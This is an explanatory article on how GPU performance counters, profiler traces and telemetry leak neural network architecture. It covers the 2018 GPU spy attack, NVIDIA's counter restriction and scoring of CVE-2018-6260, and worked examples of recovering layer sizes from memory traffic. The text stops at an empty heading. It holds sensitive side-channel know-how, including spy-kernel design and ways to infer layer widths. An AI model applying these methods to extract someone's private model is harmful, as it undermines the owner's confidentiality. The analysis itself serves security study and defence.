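# GPU performance counters and profiler data as a side channel that reveals neural network architecture

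## How a neural network shows in GPU measurements

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that performs many simple calculations in parallel. Most large neural networks run on GPUs. The chip and its driver software record measurements of their work, such as the number of bytes moved through memory, the time a calculation took and the power the card drew. Programmers use these measurements to find out why their code is slow. Someone without access to a network's files can also use them to work out what kind of network is running. Security researchers call this kind of measurable by-product a side channel.

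GPU measurements mainly reveal the network's architecture, which is the types, number, sizes and connections of its layers. A layer is one stage of the calculation, which takes numbers from the stage before and produces new ones for the next. Its size is one of the hyperparameters, the settings that a designer chooses, such as layer width, filter size or batch size. The architecture does not include the weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that the network learned in training.

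Developers have reason to keep a network's architecture secret because it has commercial value and because knowing it helps people construct inputs that fool the network (Weerasena and Mishra, 2023, *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*). In *Rendered Insecure*, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018) reported what they believed to be the first general side-channel attacks on GPUs, including one against a neural network.

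### From layers to kernels

A developer writes a network as a series of layers in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, but no unit of the GPU corresponds to a layer. According to *InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2026), the framework passes each layer's calculations to NVIDIA's libraries, cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and cuDNN for convolution. These libraries launch kernels, which are functions that run on the GPU in many threads at once. In the paper's measurements, the image classifier GoogLeNet launched 2,370 kernels over ten runs, or 237 per run, and the language model RoBERTa launched 325 per run.

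The kernels differ in how much arithmetic they do per byte of data they move. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* sorts a network's operations into three categories. Dot-product operations, such as fully connected layers and convolutions, multiply weights by incoming values. Reductions, such as pooling and normalisation, compute one value from a range of others. Elementwise operations treat each number separately, as ReLU does when it replaces negative values with zero. A fully connected layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs performs about 315 operations per byte when it processes a batch of 512 inputs. Pooling over a 3×3 window performs 2.25, and ReLU performs 0.25. An observer who can measure this ratio can therefore tell arithmetic-heavy layers from lighter ones like pooling and ReLU without knowing anything else about the program.

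All of these kernels run on the same few hardware components. The processor cores are grouped into what NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. An A100, the data-centre GPU in NVIDIA's example, has 108 SMs, a 40 MB L2 cache and 80 GB of main memory. The later H200 has 132 SMs, a 50 MB L2 cache and 141 GB of main memory (Elafrou and Thomas Collignon, 2024, *Introduction to CUDA Performance Optimization*). Each kernel divides its threads into blocks, and the GPU places each block on one SM. Inside the SM, the threads run in groups of 32, called warps, and the SM's schedulers choose which warps may issue an instruction in each clock cycle. Each SM has its own small caches, but all SMs share the L2 cache and main memory.

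Two programs on one GPU also share these resources. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets kernels from several programs run at the same time, so they may compete even for the cores and schedulers inside an SM. With time-slicing, the programs take turns. Either way, one program can slow another down or push its data out of a cache. Most spying between programs depends on this interference, which is called contention.

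Matrix multiplication carries most of the information about layer sizes. GPUs turn convolutions into matrix multiplications as well. According to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, the library cuts the output matrix into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to one block of threads. The available tiles typically range from 256×128 down to 64×64. The kernel names that Anwar and colleagues collected include the tile size. For example, "volta_sgemm_128x64_tn" is a matrix multiplication in 128×64 tiles, written for NVIDIA's Volta generation of GPUs.

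cuBLAS uses a heuristic to choose matrix multiplication kernels from a small set of tile sizes, so many layer sizes share a kernel name. Anwar and colleagues' conclusion that each combination of layer type and size maps to a specific kernel is therefore too strong for matrix multiplication. Kernel names are more informative when combined with call counts. In ten runs, RoBERTa called the 128×64 kernel 720 times and a 128×128 kernel 240 times, or 72 and 24 times per run. These counts match what one would expect from 24 identical blocks of layers, each with three multiplications that use the first kernel and one that uses the second.

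### Counters, traces and telemetry

A performance counter is a hardware tally of events. The counters that Naghibijouybari and colleagues list include reads and writes of main memory, L2 cache hits, instructions by type, and the reasons a warp had to wait. NVIDIA's tools read the counters through CUPTI, the programming interface for profilers. NVIDIA calls the raw tally an "event" and a figure that software calculates from events a "metric". Some metrics involve estimation. For example, if only four of a GPU's eight multiprocessors have counters, the profiler adds the four counts and doubles the sum.

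The hardware can also collect only a limited number of counters at once. NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* describes the usual workaround, in which the profiler saves the memory that a kernel can access, runs the kernel, restores the memory, and runs the kernel again with other counters switched on. This works for someone who controls the program being measured. A spy can rerun its own kernel, but it can't make the victim repeat what it was doing, so each pass measures the victim at a different point in its execution.

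An activity trace records which kernels and memory copies ran, when, and for how long. It does not include cache misses, but it preserves the order of these operations, and the order of the kernels follows the order of the layers. Profilers can also summarize a trace. The aggregate mode of nvprof, NVIDIA's older command-line profiler, lists each kernel by name with its number of calls and its total, average, shortest and longest duration, but omits the order in which the kernels ran.

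Device telemetry consists of readings for the whole GPU: memory in use, utilisation, clock speed, temperature and power. Data centres collect them routinely to check that their machines are busy and cool. These readings are much coarser than their names suggest. According to *nvmlUtilization_t*, a reference page for NVIDIA's monitoring library, GPU utilisation is the percentage of the last sample period in which at least one kernel was running, and a sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second. A kernel that keeps a single SM busy for the whole period therefore gives the same 100% reading as one that fills the chip.

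Telemetry can distinguish a small network from a large one. Anwar and colleagues ran GoogLeNet, with about 6 million learned parameters, and RoBERTa, with about 355 million, on the same Tesla T4 card. Average power was 27.9 watts for GoogLeNet and 34.5 for RoBERTa, and peak power differed more, at 31.8 and 56.6 watts. Telemetry also includes the amount of free memory, which an ordinary program can check repeatedly to track when another program allocates memory and how much.

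### Four positions of an observer

What these data are worth depends on where the observer stands.

A spy is a program that runs on the same GPU as its victim and reads counters only for its own kernels. Those counters can still leak information about the victim, even when they correctly separate one program's events from another's. According to NVIDIA's documentation for the older counter interface, each value is attributed to the context that the user is profiling, even while other contexts run, except for the counters on NVLink, the connection between chips. (A context is the GPU address space and state that belong to one program.) But if the victim's kernel fills the L2 cache with its own data, it evicts the spy's data, and the spy's next read is a miss. The interface correctly counts that miss as the spy's, although the victim caused it.

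Measuring the victim indirectly gives the spy less detail. On a CPU, an attacker can sometimes work out which cache line a victim touched. Naghibijouybari and colleagues consider that virtually impossible on a GPU, where thousands of threads share small caches and an attacker can't tell which thread caused a given miss. Their spy relied on aggregate measures, such as how much the victim interfered with it over an interval.

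A user who profiles a program he runs himself gets its kernel names, call counts and counters directly. This can still be a side channel, because he may be able to run the program without being able to open it. In the scenario of Anwar and colleagues, the network comes as an executable file, and the user can only give it inputs and see its outputs. Profiling the program as it runs then reveals information that the packaging was supposed to hide.

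A machine's administrator can measure the whole GPU, including other people's programs. A cloud provider normally has this access to its customers' activity, so it doesn't have to rely on contention or guess whose activity it is measuring. *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, NVIDIA's support page about profiling permissions, distinguishes access within one context, access to the entire device, and hardware tracing of the entire device, which recent NVIDIA drivers can grant separately.

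An attacker's program that cannot read any counters can still time its own operations, which requires no profiling permission. If it runs at the same time as the victim, its operations take longer when both need the same hardware unit. If the two take turns on the GPU, the wait between the program's turns shows how long the victim's kernel ran.

### One layer, worked through

For example, a fully connected layer might multiply an m×k input by a k×n weight matrix, with m = 512, k = 4,096 and n = 11,008. The network processes m rows together, such as 512 images or 512 pieces of text, and for each row the layer receives k numbers and produces n. Each of the mn outputs is a sum of k products, and each product requires one multiplication and one addition, so the layer needs F = 2mkn operations. At two bytes per weight, reading the weight matrix once transfers B = 2kn bytes.

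| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (F) | 2mkn | 46,170,898,432 |
| Bytes of weights read (B) | 2kn | 90,177,536 |
| Bytes of input read | 2mk | 4,194,304 |
| Bytes of output written | 2mn | 11,272,192 |

An observer who knows only F and B can calculate m, since F/B = m = 512. This value depends on how the network is being used at the moment and reveals little about its design. Half of B gives kn = 45,088,768, but the observer cannot determine k and n separately, because substituting m into F only gives the same product. A layer with 8,192 inputs and 5,504 outputs would produce the same two measurements, as would the original layer with its inputs and outputs swapped.

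The product of the two widths is 43 × 2²⁰, which 42 ordered pairs of whole numbers can form. But designers rarely pick arbitrary widths, which narrows the choice. NVIDIA advises its users that matrix multiplication with two-byte numbers is most efficient when the dimensions are multiples of 8, or of 64 on an A100. If both widths are multiples of 64, 18 ordered pairs remain. If both also lie between 1,024 and 32,768, there are four possibilities, each in either order: 2,048 and 22,016; 4,096 and 11,008; 8,192 and 5,504; 16,384 and 2,752.

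The neighbouring layers narrow the possibilities further, since the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. If the next layer shows the same product, 45,088,768, it must have k outputs, because it takes n inputs. The network widens and then returns to its old width. If the layer after that has a product of 16,777,216, or 2²⁴, then k must divide 2²⁴, because that layer takes k inputs. So k cannot contain the factor 43, which settles which number in each pair is k and leaves four pairs. If the observer also assumes that this third layer keeps the width unchanged, k is the square root of 16,777,216, which is 4,096, and n must be 11,008. That assumption is a guess about how people build networks, but a good one for an observer who already has an idea of the network's family.

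Convolutions have a similar constraint. In Weerasena and Mishra's notation, an input of width X gives an output of width (X − R + 2Pd)/St + 1, where R is the filter width, Pd the padding at each edge and St the step the filter moves by. With an input width of 227 and a step of 4, a filter of width 11 with no padding gives an output width of 55, and so does a filter of width 13 with a padding of 1. The input and output widths alone therefore cannot distinguish the two filters, and such ambiguities accumulate over a network. Weerasena and Mishra cite an earlier attack, based on an accelerator's memory traffic and execution time, that ended with 24 possible structures for the image classifier AlexNet.

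The calculation so far counts a single read of each weight and ignores all other traffic. With inputs and outputs included, the layer moves 105.6 million bytes, and the ratio of operations to bytes falls from 512 to 437. An observer who mistook all traffic for weights would underestimate m by 15%. Kernels also read data repeatedly. With tiles 256 rows high, the 512 rows of output need two rows of tiles, each of which reads the entire weight matrix. The second read may or may not find the weights in the L2 cache, so counters at the cache and at main memory can give quite different values for B.

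Padding also makes it harder to infer a layer's dimensions from operation counts, because the GPU performs as many operations on a mostly empty tile as on a full one. With tiles 128 columns wide, every n from 10,881 to 11,008 requires 86 columns of tiles and the same number of executed operations. If the observer knows kn only to within 1%, more than 2,000 pairs of multiples of 64 are possible values for k and n, compared with 18 if kn is known exactly.

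A well-placed observer, however, has more than F and B to work with. Dividing the operations by the bytes of output gives k, provided that a counter records all the output. It might miss some, because 11.3 million bytes would fit in the A100's L2 cache, and the next kernel might read part of the output before it reaches main memory. A user with a profiler can more easily read how many thread blocks the kernel launched. With 256×128 tiles, this layer launches 2 × 86 = 172 blocks, and the same layer with inputs and outputs exchanged would launch 64. So the user and the administrator can mostly resolve the ambiguity between k and n, which is serious for somebody who knows only the traffic.

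The program with only a clock can estimate the width n much less precisely. In NVIDIA's example, each of the A100's 108 SMs handles one 256×128 tile at a time, so 172 tiles take two rounds. Any n from 6,913 to 13,824 also takes two rounds, and because a partly filled round lasts nearly as long as a full one, all these widths take nearly the same time. In practice, cuBLAS makes the jumps in duration less abrupt by choosing other tile sizes, but duration still gives only a rough estimate of width.

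Telemetry is even coarser. At the A100's peak rate of 312 trillion operations a second, the layer takes about 0.15 milliseconds, so more than 1,100 such layers would fit into the shortest sample period of the utilisation reading.

### Why the values of the weights stay hidden

These formulas do not include the values of the weights. In dense arithmetic, the GPU carries out every multiplication with the same instruction, even when a weight is zero, so m, k and n fix the amount of work. The addresses that a kernel reads depend on a weight's position in the matrix, not its value. Two networks with the same architecture but entirely different training therefore produce nearly the same counts, as do a published model and a version fine-tuned without changing its layers.

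The way GPUs handle branches removes another possible leak. On ordinary processors, an attacker can often tell which side of an "if" a program took. The threads of a GPU warp execute together, so if some need one side and some the other, the warp runs both. Naghibijouybari and colleagues point out that this evens out the signal that many attacks on ordinary processors depend on.

Anwar and colleagues profiled their networks on all-zero inputs, which make many of the numbers inside a network meaningless, and the profiles still differed from one architecture to another. This is indirect evidence about the weights, since it concerns the inputs, but the same reasoning applies because the kernels did the same work regardless of the values.

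Some software and hardware skip multiplications by zero, typically after a developer has pruned the network by removing its least important weights. The operation count then depends on how many weights are zero, and the pattern of memory reads may depend on where they are. Pruning a fixed share of every group of weights reveals less, because it changes the operation count by a known factor regardless of the remaining values.

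Power is the other exception. A circuit uses energy when its bits switch between 0 and 1, and the number of switches depends on the values passing through it, so two multiplications of identical shape can draw slightly different power. Weights are hard to recover from this difference with ordinary telemetry, because the sensor reports one figure for the entire card while thousands of multiplications run at once.

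## 2018–2019: The first demonstration and NVIDIA's response

At a security conference in Toronto in October 2018, Naghibijouybari and colleagues presented four attacks in which one program on a GPU spied on another. The spy needed only the permissions of an ordinary user. Three of the attacks targeted people browsing the web, and one targeted a neural network.

The researchers tested their defences on one of the web attacks. In that attack, the spy repeatedly queried the driver for the amount of free GPU memory while a browser drew a page. Pages contain different numbers and sizes of objects, so each produced its own series of memory allocations. A classifier trained on such series recognised the front pages of 200 popular websites with 90.4% precision. The same readings revealed when someone typed a character into a password box, because the browser sent the whole box to the GPU again after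 each keystroke. A separate attack recognised the 200 pages from performance counters, with 93.0% precision.

### The spy and its victim

The victim in the neural network attack was a back-propagation program from Rodinia, a benchmark collection. Back-propagation, the usual way to train a network, works out how much each weight contributed to the error in the output, then adjusts it. The researchers varied only the number of neurons (the values a layer holds) in the network's input layer, between 64 and 65,536, and recorded ten runs at each size.

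The spy and victim programs ran at the same time under MPS. The researchers assumed that the spy was already on the victim's GPU. In a cloud, an attacker would first have to get the spy onto the same machine, which the researchers treated as a separate problem that others had studied.

Because a spy program can read only its own counters, it has to run work that the victim will disturb. This spy ran at least one block of threads on every SM, since some counters belong to individual SMs. Different warps used different hardware in parallel, including the caches, main memory and several kinds of arithmetic unit. This variety mattered because if the spy had only done arithmetic, its counters would hardly have changed when the victim filled the L2 cache.

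The spy launched several hundred kernels in a row, enough to span one complete kernel of the victim, and collected one set of counter values from each. A trace covered 100 of these spy kernels. The researchers then reduced each counter's series to a few statistics, such as its minimum, maximum, slope, mean and standard deviation. They also calculated skewness, which measures how lopsided the values are, and kurtosis, which is high when much of the variation comes from a few extreme values. These counters separated the input sizes best:

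| Counter | What it measures | Most informative statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Device memory write transactions | Writes to main memory | Skewness, standard deviation, mean, kurtosis |
| Framebuffer read sectors | Read requests to main memory | Skewness, kurtosis |
| Unified cache throughput | Bytes per second through the cache inside the SMs | Skewness, standard deviation |
| Issue stalls | Warps waiting instead of issuing an instruction | Skewness, standard deviation |
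| L2 read and write misses | Requests for data that the L2 cache did not hold | Kurtosis |

The mean appears only once in this table, although one might expect it to be the obvious measure of how much a victim interferes. The researchers did not explain why the shape of the series mattered more, but a simplified model suggests a reason. Suppose a counter reads a during an undisturbed spy kernel and a + h during a disturbed one, and the victim disturbs a fraction p of the kernels in the trace. The mean is then a + ph and the standard deviation is h√(p(1 − p)), so both depend on the strength of the disturbance. The skewness is (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)), which depends only on p. (If contention lowers the reading instead of raising it, the sign changes.)

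In a trace with only two levels, the skewness is 2.67 if the victim runs for 10% of the trace, 0.87 if it runs for 30%, and 0 if it runs for half. A larger input layer usually makes the victim's kernel run longer, so it would change the skewness even if it disturbed each spy kernel no more than a small layer does. Real traces have more than two levels, but on this reading much of the spy's signal came from how long the victim was busy.

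### What the classifier recovered

The researchers trained three standard classifiers on the traces. The most accurate was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the three training traces most similar to a new one and uses their sizes to label it. They tested it by ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the traces and testing on the rest, and repeating this until they had tested on every trace. Its precision was 88.6%, its recall (the share of traces of a given size that it labelled correctly) was 86.3%, and its F1 score was 86.6%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had an F1 score of 85.5%, and naive Bayes, a simpler method, had 80.0%.

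All of these results come from one NVIDIA desktop card, a GeForce GTX 745. The researchers confirmed that the vulnerabilities also existed on an older-generation Tesla K40 and a newer-generation Titan V, but published no accuracy figures for those cards.

The paper gives the range of input sizes but not how many sizes were tested. The recall figures suggest there were eight. With ten traces for each size, average recall should equal the share of all traces that the classifier got right. The three classifiers had recalls of 80.0%, 85.0% and 86.3%, which match 64, 68 and 69 correct answers out of 80, and no other number of sizes below sixteen fits all three figures. If so, the nearest-neighbour classifier beat the random forest by only one trace, which is no reason to prefer it. Random guessing would have been right one time in eight, so the leak is not in doubt.

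The spy recovered only the size of the input layer, which is among the less secret details of a network. It usually follows from the data. A greyscale image of 256 × 256 pixels, for example, has 65,536 values, and a person who can submit images to a network often knows what size it accepts. A competitor would be more interested in the number of hidden layers, their types and their widths, none of which the researchers varied.

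The sizes were also far apart. The largest was 1,024 times the smallest, so with eight sizes, each would be about 2.7 times the previous one on average. The experiment does not show that the spy could tell 4,096 inputs from 4,160, and someone reconstructing an unknown network would need that kind of accuracy.

This was closed-set identification as well. The classifier could output only the input sizes in its training data, so it would have mislabeled a network with any other size as one of those. To collect the training data, the researchers ran the victim's program themselves at every size. Anyone can do that with a benchmark, but an attacker targeting a company's private network has no copy to run and would have to hope that a substitute interferes with the spy in the same way.

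Finally, the program was small. The researchers correctly wrote that the number of spy kernels could grow with the length of the victim. But Anwar and colleagues measured 237 kernel launches in a single run of GoogLeNet, and the harder part of spying on such a network would be working out where one layer stops and the next begins, which the spy would have to do before it could estimate the size of either. The Rodinia experiment did not test this.

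The claims made for the experiment were broader than its results. Naghibijouybari and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the spy could derive a network's "internal parameters". Ober (2018), writing for the university's press office in *New attacks on graphics processors endanger user privacy*, described the extraction of a "secret neural network structure" and gave the number of neurons in one layer of a deep network as an example. This is close to what they did, although the published test did not include a deep network. The statement opens by warning that attackers can use a GPU to "break into cloud-based applications", which the experiment did not demonstrate.

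### Limits on rate and precision

The researchers thought it impractical to stop programs from sharing a GPU or to redesign the hardware. They also considered removing the measurements altogether, but programmers need them to tune their code. They therefore tested ways of making the measurements less detailed, by limiting how often a program could take a reading or by rounding the result.

They ran these tests only on website fingerprinting through the free-memory reading, using 50 websites and retraining the classifier each time with the limit in place. Without a limit, the spy could take a reading every 60 microseconds, or about 16,000 a second. Cutting this to two a second still left a precision of around 40%. Rounding readings to steps of 8,192 KB, far larger than the smallest and most common allocations of 128 KB, worked better and reduced precision to about 7%. Steps of 4,096 KB combined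 with a rate limit reduced it to almost 4%. Random guessing among 50 websites would be right 2% of the time, so the combination removed nearly all of the useful signal.

They also measured how quickly two cooperating programs could pass a message through the free-memory reading, with one program allocating memory to send a 1 and doing nothing to send a 0. With no limit on how often the other program could take readings, they sent about 4,000 bits a second. This fell to 910 bits a second at 1,000 readings a second, 98 at 100 readings and 2 at two readings. These figures are a generous estimate of what a spy could learn, because an ordinary victim doesn't deliberately send data.

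The researchers wrote that they believed similar limits would work for performance counters but had not tested them. The results may not carry over. Memory readings miss anything a browser allocates and frees between two readings, but a counter adds up events, so a spy that reads it less often loses the timing and keeps the total. Rounding also has less effect when the total is large compared with the rounding step. A network in service repeats much the same calculation thousands of times, so a spy could average over many runs, whereas a person may open a web page only once. Rate and precision limits might still have weakened the neural network attack, but the drop from 90% to 4% is poor evidence of how much, because it came from a different attack using a different measurement.

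### What the journal version added

*Side Channel Attacks on GPUs* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the work for an IEEE journal, repeated the neural network experiment with the same figures. The researchers now called the experiment a "proof of concept" and wrote that they believed the same principles could extend to arbitrary machine learning models, but they did not test this.

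The researchers ranked the counter statistics by information gain, which measures how much knowing a statistic reduces uncertainty about the input size, and kept the best 20. They had expected the cache and memory counters to do well, since programs running side by side compete for both. Issue stalls were useful because a warp may have to wait for an arithmetic unit or for memory, so this one counter reflects contention for either.

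The most important addition for neural networks is a short passage about GPUs that use time-slicing instead of MPS, so the spy and the victim never run at the same moment. The researchers launched many very short spy kernels so that some would run between the victim's kernels. They found that the spy's counters still varied with the victim's parameters, because switching between programs slows the next kernel, particularly in its use of the caches and memory. The spy therefore doesn't need MPS, a service that somebody has to switch on. The researchers reported no accuracy for this method, so the passage shows only that a signal exists.

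The researchers also looked at integrated GPUs, which share a chip and memory with the CPU. These have no separate reading of free GPU memory, but they do have performance counters. Intel, for example, provides an interface to counters for stall time and memory throughput, which other programs on the GPU can affect. The researchers reported verifying similar leakage on integrated GPUs, but again gave no accuracy figures.

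Another result, on web browsers, also bears on the neural network experiment. In 2018 the researchers trained their website classifier on full-screen windows and tested it on two smaller ones, where it was right 82% and 63% of the time. In the journal version, they repeated the test with 100 websites and a wider set of window sizes, and precision fell below 10%. They did not explain the difference. They then used one classifier to estimate the window size and a second, trained on that size, to classify the trace, which brought the F1 score back to between 92% and 95%.

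The website attack depended heavily on window size, which the researchers had at first held constant, and they could restore the attack only by collecting training data for every window size. In the neural network experiment, they varied only the input size. Batch size, number format and GPU model could each disturb the classifier as window size did, but the published figures don't show by how much.

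### Two scores for one vulnerability

The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA before publication. On 9 November, NVIDIA (2018) published a short notice in which it named the paper, promised a new driver and rated the problem 2.2 out of 10, or low. The vulnerability was listed as CVE-2018-6260 in the public catalogue of security flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database published its entry on 13 November, with NVIDIA's description of a flaw that "may allow access to application data processed on the GPU" through the performance counters (NVD's *CVE-2018-6260 Detail* (2018)). The database's score was 5.5, or medium.

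Both scores use version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, in which an analyst answers a fixed set of questions and each answer has a numerical weight. Ubuntu's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018) lists the answers behind the 5.5, and NVIDIA published its own. They agree that an attacker needs local access to the machine and an ordinary user account, and that he can neither alter data nor stop the system. They disagree on the following points:

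| Question | NVIDIA (2.2) | US database (5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| How complex is the attack? | High complexity (0.44) | Low complexity (0.77) |
| Must another user do something? | Yes (0.62) | No (0.85) |
| How much confidential information leaks? | Low impact (0.22) | High impact (0.56) |

The score for a flaw of this type is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place. The first part is 8.22 multiplied by the weights for access, complexity, privileges and user interaction, where local access has a weight of 0.55 and an ordinary account has 0.62. The second is 6.42 multiplied by the weight for confidentiality. NVIDIA's answers give 0.76 + 1.41 = 2.18, which rounds up to 2.2, and the database's answers give 1.83 + 3.60 = 5.43, which rounds up to 5.5. The difference in confidentiality ratings accounts for about two thirds of the gap.

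NVIDIA's answer to that question fits the neural network experiment better. In the scoring system, a low impact means that an attacker obtains some restricted information but can't choose what, or that the loss is limited. The size of an input layer is a good example. The website attack through the counters revealed something more personal, but it also picked an answer from a list and read none of the page's contents. The database's analysts work from public information, and a reader of NVIDIA's description could reasonably conclude that the leak was serious. The description refers to "access to application data", which goes further than anything the researchers did with counters.

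The attack also counted as complex under the scoring system because it depended on conditions outside the attacker's control, such as sharing a GPU with the victim. It is less clear whether the attack required user interaction. In Ober's statement, the victim installs an app that contains the spy, which counts as interaction and makes sense on a home computer. On a shared server, the attacker can start the spy himself. The difference is small, since the score would be 2.5 with no user interaction and NVIDIA's other answers unchanged.

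NVIDIA cautions in its security bulletins that its ratings average the risk over many kinds of installation and may not match the risk on a particular one. Most of those computers have only one user, so there are no other users' programs to spy on. A university server where strangers run programs on the same card was at more risk than a score of 2.2 implies.

### Counters for administrators only

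NVIDIA released the fix in February 2019. In its *Security Bulletin* (2019), dated 22 February, NVIDIA thanks the four researchers and lists the counter problem with seven other vulnerabilities, all in the Windows driver, with scores between 6.5 and 8.8. The counter problem was the only reason for the Linux update. The main fixed versions were 418.43 for Linux and 419.17 for Windows, with separate releases for older driver series and some data-centre cards.

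From these versions on, NVIDIA's drivers could reserve the performance counters for administrators, which on Linux means root and users with CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a broad administrative privilege. Under this restriction, an ordinary user who starts a profiler gets an error instead of counter values. NVIDIA's support page for that error still cites the 2018 paper as the reason for the restriction.

The rule applies even to users who want to measure only their own programs. Letting users read only their own counters would not have stopped the 2018 attack, because the spy program never read another program's counters. To allow that access and still prevent the attack, NVIDIA would have had to remove the effect of contention from the counters. This would have made them less useful to programmers, who use them partly to find out why their code had to wait.

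The restriction also has to be in the driver, not just in the profiling tools, because users can supply their own copy of CUPTI. According to NVIDIA's *CUPTI User's Guide* (2019), new drivers continue to work with old versions of CUPTI. If only the newest version blocked access to the counters, an attacker could use an older one.

An administrator who only installed the new driver could have left the counters open on Windows. The bulletin warns that "more action is required" for this one vulnerability and refers Windows users to a page of the NVIDIA Control Panel and Linux users to a section of the driver's manual. The release notes for 419.17, as quoted in the forum thread *Latest Nvidia Drivers Patch Security Vulnerabilities*, also require additional steps to shut out ordinary users. Naked Security, a security news site, described these as several manual steps in the control panel. On Linux,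 the restriction is the default, according to *Chapter 9. Known Issues* in NVIDIA's driver manual.

Some machines received no update. The Linux distribution Ubuntu sent the fixed driver 390.116 to users of its 2018 releases but marked several older driver packages as "Ignored" because no updates were available for them. One was the 384 series on Ubuntu 16.04, the set-up Naghibijouybari and colleagues had used in their experiments, with driver 384.11. NVIDIA fixed the 384 series for its Tesla data-centre cards, but the bulletin lists no such fix for GeForce cards like their GTX 745. Someone with the same set-up would have had to move to a newer driver series to close the leak.

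Administrators could also undo the restriction. According to the Linux manual, those who accept the security risk can open the counters to all users with one setting when the driver loads. In 2019 that setting covered the whole machine, so an administrator who wanted to let one developer profile code had to let every user do it or give that developer much wider powers. NVIDIA introduced finer permissions later, with the R565 and R610 drivers. For a while, some Windows administrators couldn't reopen the counters because driver 425.25 for Tesla cards, which NVIDIA shipped in May 2019, had a bug that stopped the control panel from changing the setting. NVIDIA advised them to use a different driver or driver mode.

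The fix covered only the counters. The researchers had also reported the free-memory reading, which they had used to time keystrokes in a password box, but NVIDIA did not mention it in its description of the vulnerability. NVIDIA also did not mention a third source of information in the 2018 paper, which was how long the spy's own operations take.

### Activity tracing returns

NVIDIA at first restricted more than the performance counters. According to the CUPTI guide, the vulnerability required profiling tools to disable all their features for users without administrator rights. Starting with drivers 418.43 and 419.17, these users could no longer collect even activity traces of their own programs, although the 2018 attack had not used such traces.

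NVIDIA reversed this part in November 2019 with version 10.2 of CUDA, its software for general computing on GPUs. Ordinary users could trace their programs again, while performance counters stayed closed to them. Unless an administrator had changed the setting, an ordinary user's access to measurements of his own programs developed as follows:

| Software | Activity traces | Performance counters |
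|---|---|---|
| Drivers before February 2019 | Available | Available |
| Drivers 418.43 and 419.17 with tools before CUDA 10.2 | Blocked | Blocked |
| CUDA 10.2, from November 2019 | Available | Blocked |

The guide limits the change to "desktop platforms". NVIDIA's support page contrasts "Linux Desktop" with embedded systems such as its computers for cars, so "desktop platforms" probably includes servers. CUDA 10.2 also added tracing on virtual GPUs, which are used to share one card among several virtual machines, but CUPTI did not support counters on virtual GPUs for any user.

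The distinction makes sense when a spy shares a GPU with its victim. A trace of the spy's own kernels shows that contention slowed some of them, which the spy could already measure with a clock. The trace contains none of the counters that had worked best in 2018. CUDA 10.2 therefore did not re-enable the attack that had led to the restriction.

A CUPTI trace revealed much more to a user who could run a program but not look inside it. CUPTI collects the trace from within that program, so the trace contains the network's own kernels. Since CUDA 9.0, CUPTI has also been able to record the size and time of each GPU memory allocation.

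The missing counts of operations and bytes moved would add little in the earlier example of a fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs. The user can typically read the tile size, say 256×128, from the kernel's name, and the record of a kernel launch includes the number of thread blocks in each direction. If the library assigns one block to each tile, the record shows 2 blocks in one direction and 86 in the other. As before, 86 columns of tiles put the output width between 10,881 and 11,008, and if the designer chose a multiple of 64, the width is either 10,944 or 11,008. The launch record doesn't include the input width of 4,096, but this is the same as the previous layer's output width, which the user can estimate in the same way from the previous matrix multiplication in the trace.

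## 2018–2020: Recovering whole layer sequences from memory traffic and counters

The 2018 spy recovered the size of one layer, but rebuilding a network requires the full, ordered list of layers, with their sizes and connections. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups tried to obtain that list, mostly by measuring how much data each step of the calculation moved to and from main memory. They worked mainly on convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time.

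### Four layers from their traffic

Memory traffic is informative because a layer normally writes its output to memory and the next layer reads it back. The amount written gives the number of outputs. If a layer reads more than the previous layer wrote, the excess is mostly weights.

Suppose a small classifier processes one colour image of 32×32 pixels at a time and runs as four kernels. Each number takes four bytes, so an observer who knows this can divide the bytes by four and obtain these volumes:

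| Kernel | Values read | Values written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,800 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 65,536 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 180,224 | 10 |

The last kernel is the easiest to identify. It reads 163,840 more values than the third kernel wrote, and 163,840 is 16,384 × 10, or one weight for every pair of an input and an output. That is a fully connected layer with ten outputs. (The example leaves out biases, the constants that many layers add to their outputs.)

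The third kernel reads only the second kernel's output, so it has no weights. It writes a quarter as many values as it reads, as a pooling layer does when it halves the width and height of an image.

The second kernel reads as many values as it writes, as ReLU does. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel (the output of one filter), reads only slightly more than it writes. With 64 channels, it reads about 256 extra values, or 0.4% more than ReLU, a difference that noise could easily hide. But designers rarely put normalisation between a convolution and a pooling layer without a ReLU as well, so ReLU is the better guess.

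The first kernel reads the image, which contains 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 values, so the other 1,728 values it reads must be weights. If the output is w values wide and high, and the layer has c filters of width r, then w²c = 65,536 and 3r²c = 1,728, so r²c = 576. Dividing the first equation by the last gives (w/r)² ≈ 113.8, so w/r = 32/3. The smallest solution is a filter width of 3, an output width of 32 and 64 filters. The next has a filter width of 6 and an output width of 64, which is twice the width of the image, and an ordinary convolution doesn't produce that. The layer list is therefore convolution, ReLU, pooling, fully connected.

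The pooling layer is still ambiguous. A 2×2 window with a stride of 2 reduces a width of 32 to 16. So does a 3×3 window with the same stride and a padding of 1, because (32 − 3 + 2)/2 + 1 is 16.5, which software normally rounds down. Both versions read 65,536 values and write 16,384, and neither has weights that would reveal the window size. More precise traffic measurements therefore would not distinguish the two networks, even though they compute different things. Timing would hardly help either, since memory speed limits pooling more than arithmetic does.

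### The 24 versions of AlexNet

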